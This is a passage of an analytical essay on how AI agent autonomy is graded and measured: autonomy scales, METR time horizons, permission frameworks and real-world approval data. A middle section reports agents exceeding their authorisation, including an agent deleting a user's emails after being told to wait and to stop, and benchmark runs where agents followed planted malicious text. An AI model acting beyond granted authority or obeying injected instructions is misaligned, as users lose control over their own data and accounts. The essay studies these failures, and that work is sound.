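The levels could also help assess risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds based on whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that cannot. If the L4 agent needs only one click of approval to succeed, the two pose similar risks, but a pass-or-fail test would not show this.

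To find an agent's level they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold *T*, it is L5. If not, a user joins in and does what an approver would do, such as granting or refusing permission. If the agent still falls short, the user becomes a consultant in the next round, and so on down the ladder. Writing *S*(*k*) for the success rate when the user plays the role for level *k*, the result is

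level = the largest *k* for which *S*(*k*) ≥ *T*.

As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 70% with an approver and 85% with a consultant. The agent is L3 if the threshold *T* is 80%, L4 if it is 70% and L5 if it is 50%. Harder tasks would also lower the level. A certificate would therefore have to state the threshold and the tasks, or its level would mean very little. Running up to five rounds also takes a lot of resources, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and working up or down.

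A more serious difficulty is that the test finds the least help with which an agent succeeds, whereas a certificate is supposed to cap what the agent does without help. The two coincide for an agent that cannot proceed without approval, because it stalls in the first round and fails. But an agent with no approval step might botch the tasks when left alone and do well only when a user works alongside it. The test would rate it L2, even though nothing in its design would stop it from running unattended and damaging someone's real files. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are roughly in this condition, and a certificate that described them as collaborators would falsely reassure people that they don't act alone. A body issuing certificates would need a separate check on whether the agent ever goes ahead when it should have asked.

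### Objections to ranked levels

Levels of autonomy are ordinal, so they give an order but not distances. L4 is above L3, but nobody has shown that the step from L3 to L4 is as large as the step from L1 to L2, so neither differences between levels nor averages of them are meaningful. Suppose one company runs two agents at L3, while another runs one at L1 and one at L4. The average levels are 3 and 2.5, so the first company's agents seem more autonomous. But the numbers are only labels, and the five levels could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 without changing their order. The averages would then be 3 and 3.5, and the second company's agents would seem more autonomous. Counting the agents at or above a given level gives the same result under either numbering. Half of the second company's agents are at L4 or above, and none of the first company's are.

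Another criticism is that a single scale ranks several things at once. *Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, a 2013 paper by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, lists as myths the ideas that autonomy has one dimension and that levels of autonomy give engineers a useful scientific basis for planning. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had a lot of self-directedness but little self-sufficiency, so a single number described them poorly.

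Feng and colleagues' scale also combines action and decision autonomy in a single ranking. Going from L3 to L4 mostly moves choices, such as the format of the report, from the user to the agent. Going from L4 to L5 removes the approvals. An agent that makes no choices and needs no approvals, like the one that buys a specified laptop, doesn't properly fit any level on such a scale. The OECD's scale avoids this problem because it grades only approvals.

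An agent's level also changes with the task. Within one turn, the coding agent in its first setting is at the OECD's low level when it edits and at medium or high when it runs the tests. Bradshaw and colleagues call the phrase "autonomous system" a misnomer because nothing, including people, performs competently in every task and situation. An agent can also become more autonomous while keeping the same label. Mirsky's example of L1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing without the user's approval, but Mirsky also observes that grammar checkers now often correct errors without asking, and still calls them L1.

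Osmond and Jego (2026) make the broadest criticism, from a legal perspective. In *Mind the Gap*, they review eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks that touch on agents, and say that the approaches of the European Union's AI Act, NIST and Singapore's AI framework rest on a "levels of autonomy" fallacy because they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a chatbot becomes an agent through a change of structure, when a developer puts the model inside a loop of tool calls. Removing the people around a chatbot doesn't make it an agent, they argue, so a scale based on human involvement wrongly ranks two different kinds of system together. They want regulators to examine the tools an agent may call, its access rights and the restrictions around the loop.

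Osmond and Jego are right about the difference between a chatbot and an agent, and the A.2 rating for ChatGPT-3.5 is a good example of what goes wrong when a scale ignores it. But their argument doesn't rule out degrees of autonomy among agents. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a call. An agent makes many calls, and a developer can require confirmation for all, some or none of them without changing the loop.

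Their own paper also uses levels. It warns that defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems" would create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already have the tools and the loop that make agents risky. This is a sound objection to drawing a legal line between two levels. A developer could avoid a rule that starts at Level 4 by adding an approval step that users click through without reading, then calling the product Level 3.

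### The case for a coarse scale

Defenders of levels can concede most of this and still use them, because designers and regulators mainly need to sort systems into a few groups and treat each group differently. They rarely need a measurement in the strict sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. This use requires only that the levels be ordered, and involves no averaging.

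Different groups can also share a coarse scale. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes the SAE levels as the common language of engineers, regulators and consumers. It is hard to imagine ALFUS being used this way. An OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, says that classifying systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact could help guide governance.

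There is a little evidence that non-specialists can apply such levels. According to notes published by the OECD (2021), 38 people recruited online each used a draft of its framework to classify three AI systems. Action autonomy was among the dimensions they handled best, and a majority chose the correct level for all but two of the systems. They did worse on more technical matters, such as how a system had acquired its capabilities. The sample was small, the participants worked from short descriptions, and many others gave up on the full framework before classifying anything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later ran a larger study of four such frameworks, in which more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications. The OECD result suggests that most people can tell whether a simple system needs a person's approval to act, but an agent that needs approval for some tools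 and not others would be harder to classify.

The notes also point out that the framework doesn't consider whether anyone can reverse the system's decision. An agent that deletes a customer database after one approval has low action autonomy, while one that drafts replies in a folder all day without approval may have high action autonomy. A regulator who considered only the level would worry more about the drafting agent, even though its drafts are easier to undo than the deletion.

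Those who find a single scale too crude can use several. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) classify agentic systems on eight ranked dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy along with the other three components of agency. Such profiles separate properties that a single level combines, but they may not rank one system above another overall, which leaves no single threshold above which a rule could become stricter. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a general choice in governing AI. A switch only separates what a rule covers from what it doesn't, a ladder ranks systems by risk, and a matrix describes them along several dimensions, and each has strengths and weaknesses.

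For the coding agent, a usable compromise would be to give a level for each kind of action, such as "medium for running tests, low for edits", and to name the scale. The name is needed because a low number can mean high autonomy. In CSET's annotations for the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, Level 1 is a system that operates independently.

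## What an agent can do alone and what it is allowed to do

An agent may work alone because it is capable enough to or because nobody has restricted it. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency (managing without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A coding agent that can fix auth.ts without help but must wait for approval before every edit is self-sufficient for that job but not very self-directed. If its user turns off approvals and gives it a job it keeps getting wrong, it is self-directed but not self-sufficient for that job.

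Researchers usually measure self-sufficiency with capability tests. Self-directedness is harder to test, so they often examine what an agent's designers and users permit it to do without asking. This is an imperfect substitute, because an agent can do things that nobody permitted.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

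Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long each one takes, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so failed attempts don't affect the result. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 and the cube root of 8 is 2.

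The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which can take this form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.7, the predicted chance of success is 80% at one hour, 50% at four hours and 20% at 16 hours.

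The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, so the agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are nearly too easy to measure recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only five had measured times when METR (2026) released the suite. In May, METR added an early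 version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR updated its results again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but human times are hardest to get for them.

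Uncertainty in the human completion times affects individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

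### Difficulty, running time and independence

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can run by itself. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it often writes working code in one go and has less to look up.

An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent with a one-hour horizon could work through them for days, getting about half right. Its horizon would still be one hour, so a long running time may just reflect the number of tasks it was given.

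Even as a measure of difficulty, human time is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Although time horizons have real units, they share some of the problems of averaging levels.

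The horizon also doesn't measure how independently of people an agent works. Like other benchmarks, METR's tests leave out the user, so the horizon is the same whether or not a company makes its agent wait for approval of every command.

The horizon is closer to a measure of self-sufficiency, because the agent has to complete the task without help. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas working alone in an office often includes figuring out what the job is. The November update tested some of this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real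 work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's.

Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone would also want a success rate higher than 50%. The same curve predicts that the invented agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take about two and a half minutes. That figure relies on the far end of the curve, where the fit is least trustworthy, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The right success rate depends on the job, since a failed literature search wastes an afternoon but a failed database migration may lose the data.

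### Reading permission from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure agents' autonomy from their code, without running them. They examined the orchestration code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. This is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that an agent will damage something during one.

Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, each with three levels, and then agreed on a final score. The numbers in parentheses show how many of the ten applications ended up at each level. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well the researchers agreed.

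| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Ready-made tools for specific actions (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | Sealed container that protects the host computer (2) | Internet and host computer (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps (2) | Flexible, with a limit on exchanges (5) | Flexible, with no limit (3) | 0.67 |
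| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Only the human-in-the-loop attribute directly concerns action autonomy. The actions and environment attributes determine how much an agent can affect. Orchestration partly concerns who chooses the steps, and observability concerns whether anyone can see what happened.

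Two of the applications show why the attributes should stay separate. GPT-Academic can run any code, has access to the internet and its host computer, and has no limit on its exchanges, but it always consults its user. AutoTx uses ready-made tools in a sealed container and never consults its user. GPT-Academic could do more damage with a careless user. AutoTx has more action autonomy, but adding up the five levels would rate GPT-Academic as more autonomous.

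Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck. Let *P* be the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the applications. Three raters make three pairs, so a unanimous score counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as 1/3. Let *Pₑ* be the share expected by chance, found by squaring the proportion of ratings at each level and adding the squares. Then

kappa = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

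Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The overall kappa was 0.64, so the raters' agreement was 64% of the way from chance to perfect. By a common convention, agreement is "substantial" when kappa is above about 0.6. Orchestration and human in the loop were above that threshold, and environment was just below it.

Part of the gap between the kappas of 0.30 for actions and 0.67 for orchestration comes from the formula. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, so raters who guessed in those proportions would often agree. If the individual ratings were spread like the final scores, chance agreement (*Pₑ*) would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for actions and 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 for orchestration. Given the reported kappas, the raters would then have agreed in about 78% of pairs on actions and 80% on orchestration. Cihon and colleagues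 attribute the low figure to developers who add their own tools or a second framework, which makes the range of actions hard to trace. The difficulty is real, but kappa is a poor measure of its size when there are only ten applications and most of them are similar.

Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a score is right, either. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three human-in-the-loop levels. But an application can contain several agents, one of which talks to the user while the others work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues describe this arrangement in both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. The user's role may differ between the two, since the paper mentions that the user can be a fallback or the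 main source of input, but a single score doesn't show that both applications are arranged this way. Even an agent set to "always" may continue without an answer after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

Scoring an agent from its code without running it has other limits. Nobody can tell from the code how an agent will respond to a user's corrections, how its actions will change its surroundings, or what it will do when a service it depends on goes down. Some applications also let users build their own agents. AutoGen Studio scored at the highest level of autonomy for human in the loop, but someone could use it to build an agent that asks the user about everything.

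Code defines only part of what an agent is permitted to do. A user who writes "don't touch the billing folder" has withdrawn permission to edit that folder, but the agent's file tool can still edit it. Someone inspecting only the code would see that the agent has access and wouldn't know that the user had told it not to edit the folder.

### Capability levels and allowed levels

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose assigning capability and permission separately. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the scheme for reviewing agents inside a large business. Autonomous Capability Levels run from C1 to C5, and Allowed Autonomy Levels from A1 to A5. (The A levels are unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.0 to A.5.)

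| Level | Capability: what the agent is able to do | Allowed autonomy: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Do one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo them or other safeguards |
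| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

A reviewer starts with the agent's capability, which limits its allowed level. An agent at C3 can have an allowed level of A3 at most. The reviewer then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering what the agent could affect, whether anyone could undo its actions and who would be responsible for them. If the risk is too high, the reviewer lowers the allowed level by one and asks again. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs to be redesigned.

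Two agents with the same capability can therefore get different permissions. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a repository, which a programmer can undo, with an agent that sends irreversible commands to an industrial chemical process. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate between A1 and A3, and companies to assign A4 and A5 more selectively.

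The ceiling is sensible advice, but people don't always follow it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* took actions suited to a high level but had a poor grasp of their own limits, so they had more permission than their capability justified. The ceiling can also be too strict. A calculator that processes figures in the background all night has very little capability, so it would get A1, which requires a person to call it each time, even though having a person approve every sum would not make anything safer.

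The allowed levels follow action autonomy only from A3 upwards, as people stop approving steps and later stop setting individual goals. An agent at A1 carries out a small task, while one at A2 only gives advice. The agent at A2 therefore acts less, though it has more influence on people's decisions.

### Runs outside granted authority

An agent assigned A3 can still act as if it had A4. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory.

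The "one in five" in that title comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, built a set of tests called AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. They began with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, taken from news reports, online forums, research papers and similar sources. From these they made 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work, 242 of them variations on the original cases.

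Zhang and colleagues define authority separately for each task rather than in general. Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the job, and a list of actions that fall outside the assignment. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and lets it consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account is outside its authority. The list is based on what the original source regarded as overstepping, and it can include actions that do no harm.

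The test environment leaves both routes open. The agent has the technical access to take the forbidden action, but can finish the job without it. A simulated user answers questions if the agent asks, and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the assignment. The researchers ran every task with four models, two settings for how much reasoning the model does, and three kinds of orchestration software, which made 24 combinations and 286 × 24 = 6,864 runs. The result for each combination, and for the whole set, was

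overstepping rate = runs with at least one listed action / all runs.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, and the rate for the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Another language model judged the runs. A person who checked 100 of them without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it in 97 cases on whether the agent had overstepped. The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the software systems and in 18.9% with the third.

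The test by Zhang and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate for ordinary tasks is probably lower. On the other hand, the judges counted only the actions on each list, and an agent that overstepped in a way not listed would have passed. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the rate may not apply to an agent that works for hours and has more chances to lose track of an instruction.

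The comparisons within the test are more informative than the headline rate. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. SmarterArticles presents this as one of the study's most important findings, which is more than the statistics support. There was a clearer difference in matched tasks, where agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as those in the wording of a request or the materials for the job, and 17.6% with malicious text planted to mislead them.

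### Autonomy or poor instruction-following?

An agent oversteps when it acts without an approval it needed, and this raises its action autonomy. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and its user requires approval for four of them. The permitted share of unapproved actions is then 16 of 20, or 0.8. If the agent skips approval for two of those four, its actual share is 18 of 20, or 0.9, so disobeying the user has raised its measured action autonomy by 0.1.

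The exercised share can also match what the user permitted even when the agent makes mistakes. If the same agent asks needlessly about two of the 16 actions it was free to take, its exercised share falls back to the permitted 0.8, despite two missing requests and two needless ones. To compare an agent's behaviour with its permission, a researcher would have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

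Whether overstepping makes an agent more self-directed depends on why it overstepped. If OpenClaw had lost the instruction to wait, it was still trying to carry out the rest of Yue's request, and better memory might have prevented the deletions. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, OpenClaw replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. That reply isn't good evidence that it disobeyed deliberately, because her question reminded it of the rule.

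An agent that obeys text planted by an attacker is under the attacker's control instead of its user's. Zhang and colleagues are right to count this as exceeding the user's authority, but an agent that does whatever the latest message tells it has very little self-directedness.

Some evidence suggests that general incompetence doesn't fully explain the overstepping. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and combinations that completed more tasks didn't overstep any less. Setting the models to reason more barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, from 19.3% to 19.1%, so haste is probably not the main cause. But these results don't rule out that an agent could be very good at working out what its user wants done and poor at working out what the user wants left alone, especially when the user never stated the limit.

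Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning setting and area of work. Agents may often misjudge a limit and be corrected by the user's answer. Another possibility is that some agents are more cautious, so they both ask more and overstep less. An experiment that made the same agents ask in some runs and not in others could distinguish between these explanations.

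A better test of self-directedness would have each agent state the limits of its assignment before starting. Misunderstanding would explain why an agent crossed limits it had stated wrongly, but it would be a much weaker explanation if the agent had stated them correctly and still had them in its prompt. The researchers could also count how often agents failed to use permission they had. Random misunderstandings should produce needless requests for permission as well as unauthorised actions, so if almost all the errors were unauthorised actions, that would suggest a tendency to keep going. Even that tendency could come from training that rewards finished tasks, and an agent that deletes too many emails to tidy an inbox is still pursuing its user's goal.

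## Action autonomy observed in real use

An agent's exercised autonomy is the autonomy it shows when people use it for real work. Measuring it requires records of real sessions, because capability tests measure only what an agent can do and settings record only what it is allowed to do. A handful of AI companies hold most of these records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses such companies publish often answer the companies' own questions instead of those of outside researchers.

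The most detailed analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish, but nearly all the work is programming. The second covers the public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It includes thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the records themselves, so Claude classified them.

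### Turn duration

Anthropic times each Claude Code turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth was confined to a very small share of turns.

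A long turn may still be supervised, because requests for approval don't end a turn. The test repair in auth.ts would be one turn with or without its five approvals.

Turns can also get shorter while autonomy stays the same. Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls in 30 minutes with nobody watching. A model twice as fast would make the same calls in 15 minutes, halving the measured turn length although nobody supervised the agent any more closely. The effect can be large, since Anthropic sells a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular one. Subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job, can also shorten turns, because three ten-minute searches take 30 minutes one after another but only ten minutes side by side.

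Adding up the running time of every agent would account for the parallel work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) did this for OpenAI's Codex. According to figures from the paper given in Buteau's *agentic ai turns work into delegation*, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, and the 99th percentile was 71 hours, equivalent to almost three agents working around the clock. But an employee could reach 71 hours with a few long turns or with hundreds of short ones, so total running time is a better measure of how much work people delegate than of how independently the agents do it.

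Long turns can also contain very little work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, looked at a small sample of the longest Claude Code turns among customers of the company, which sells analytics to engineering teams. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

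Outside Anthropic, the best public data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. All three sources find that most turns are short and a few are very long.

| Source | Whose Claude Code turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
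| Jellyfish Research | Its business customers, to April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The differences between the rows don't show a trend. Jellyfish Research measures turns in whole minutes and adds one minute to each, so its median of one minute is the lowest value its method can produce. Its turns also include idle gaps. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code repository.

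Medians are a poor guide to how agents act, because people also use coding agents as chatbots. Johnston and colleagues found that about 40% of Codex turns in one week in June 2026 used no external tool. If Claude Code is similar, its median turn mostly reflects questions and small requests.

The 99.9th percentile has a different weakness: it depends on who is using the product. Suppose users take a million turns in a week and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million turns, all of them short, the percentile becomes the length of the 2,000th-longest turn, which is below 45 minutes even though existing users have changed nothing. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when Anthropic's figure fell somewhat after mid-January while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers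 may have changed the mix, and that people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks.

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn's time in which the person was active. The share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Much of this difference follows from turn length itself, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn, whether or not the person watches the rest.

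### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic reports how often Claude Code users let everything run without manual approval:

auto-approve rate = sessions with full automatic approval / all sessions.

The rate was roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and passed 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building up gradually, and partly as users changing a default they didn't like.

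The rise may also reflect differences between the people at the two ends of the curve. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published the study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise came from people changing their habits.

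The rate also treats approval as all or nothing. *Hedwig* (2026), a project on coding agents whose autonomy can vary during a job, reports from a survey of developers that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files and much lighter oversight of others. Claude Code users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands by June. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A session under such a rule might not count as fully auto-approved, even though the user would see hardly any prompts.

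Users approve 97% of the prompts that do appear. This could mean that nearly all the actions were fine or that people had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and it points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

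If a person approves everything automatically, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action would affect. If a reviewer approves a long command half a second after it appears, the approval is weak evidence of human control.

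The auto-approve rate has become harder to interpret since August 14, 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A high auto-approve rate may now mean only that people kept the default. Automatic approval also no longer means that actions go unchecked, but the check comes from software, so it does not make the agent less independent of people.

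Approving actions in advance is only one way to supervise an agent. The user can also step in while it works, which the February study measures by

interruption rate = turns interrupted by the user / all turns.

Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The experienced users approved actions less carefully, and they may have interrupted more because one form of supervision can replace the other. If Claude is about to edit the wrong file, a user who reviews each edit can refuse it at the prompt, but a user who has switched off prompts has to notice the mistake and stop the agent while it is working.

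Anthropic infers from this pattern that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the published averages don't show that the people who switched off approvals are the ones who interrupt. As an invented example, suppose experienced users never interrupt the 40% of their sessions that run on automatic approval, and interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which matches the rate Anthropic observed even if nobody supervises the automatic sessions. Reporting the interruption rate separately for sessions with and without automatic approval would show whether users interrupt both kinds.

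Harder tasks might also raise the rate. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt more difficult tasks, which would need more human input. If those tasks also have longer turns, each turn has more time for something to go wrong, so interruptions per hour of agent work would be a useful second figure.

Users interrupt Claude for many reasons besides oversight. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the code.

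Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The agent acted alone during uninterrupted turns, so a low interruption rate correctly indicates high action autonomy within a turn. It does not mean that users were satisfied or had stopped directing the work.

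### Stops the agent makes itself

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Claude also classified the reasons for its stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column below is an interpretation of what each stop required from the user.

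| Why Claude stopped | Share | What the user had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information or a decision |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | Permission |

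Only the last row is about approval in the ordinary sense. In the largest group, the agent returns a choice to the user, which has more to do with decision autonomy. Requests for credentials depend mostly on how the user set up the agent. If the user had supplied a password at the start, the agent would have stopped less often, even with the same judgement.

Baumann and colleagues found the opposite ordering, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They note that this is much lower than Anthropic's figure but don't establish why. One likely reason is that they seem to count uses of a dedicated tool for asking the user a question, whereas Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and judge why each had stopped. A reply that ended with "Should I also update the tests?" could then count as stopping to ask in Anthropic's study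 but not in theirs. The studies also cover different users and months.

Some interruptions in SWE-chat look like refused approvals. The tool call Claude Code uses to present a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users evidently waited for the plan and then redirected the agent before it changed any code. Whether to count these events as human interruptions or as agent requests for approval is partly a matter of convention, and the choice affects which of the two appears more common.

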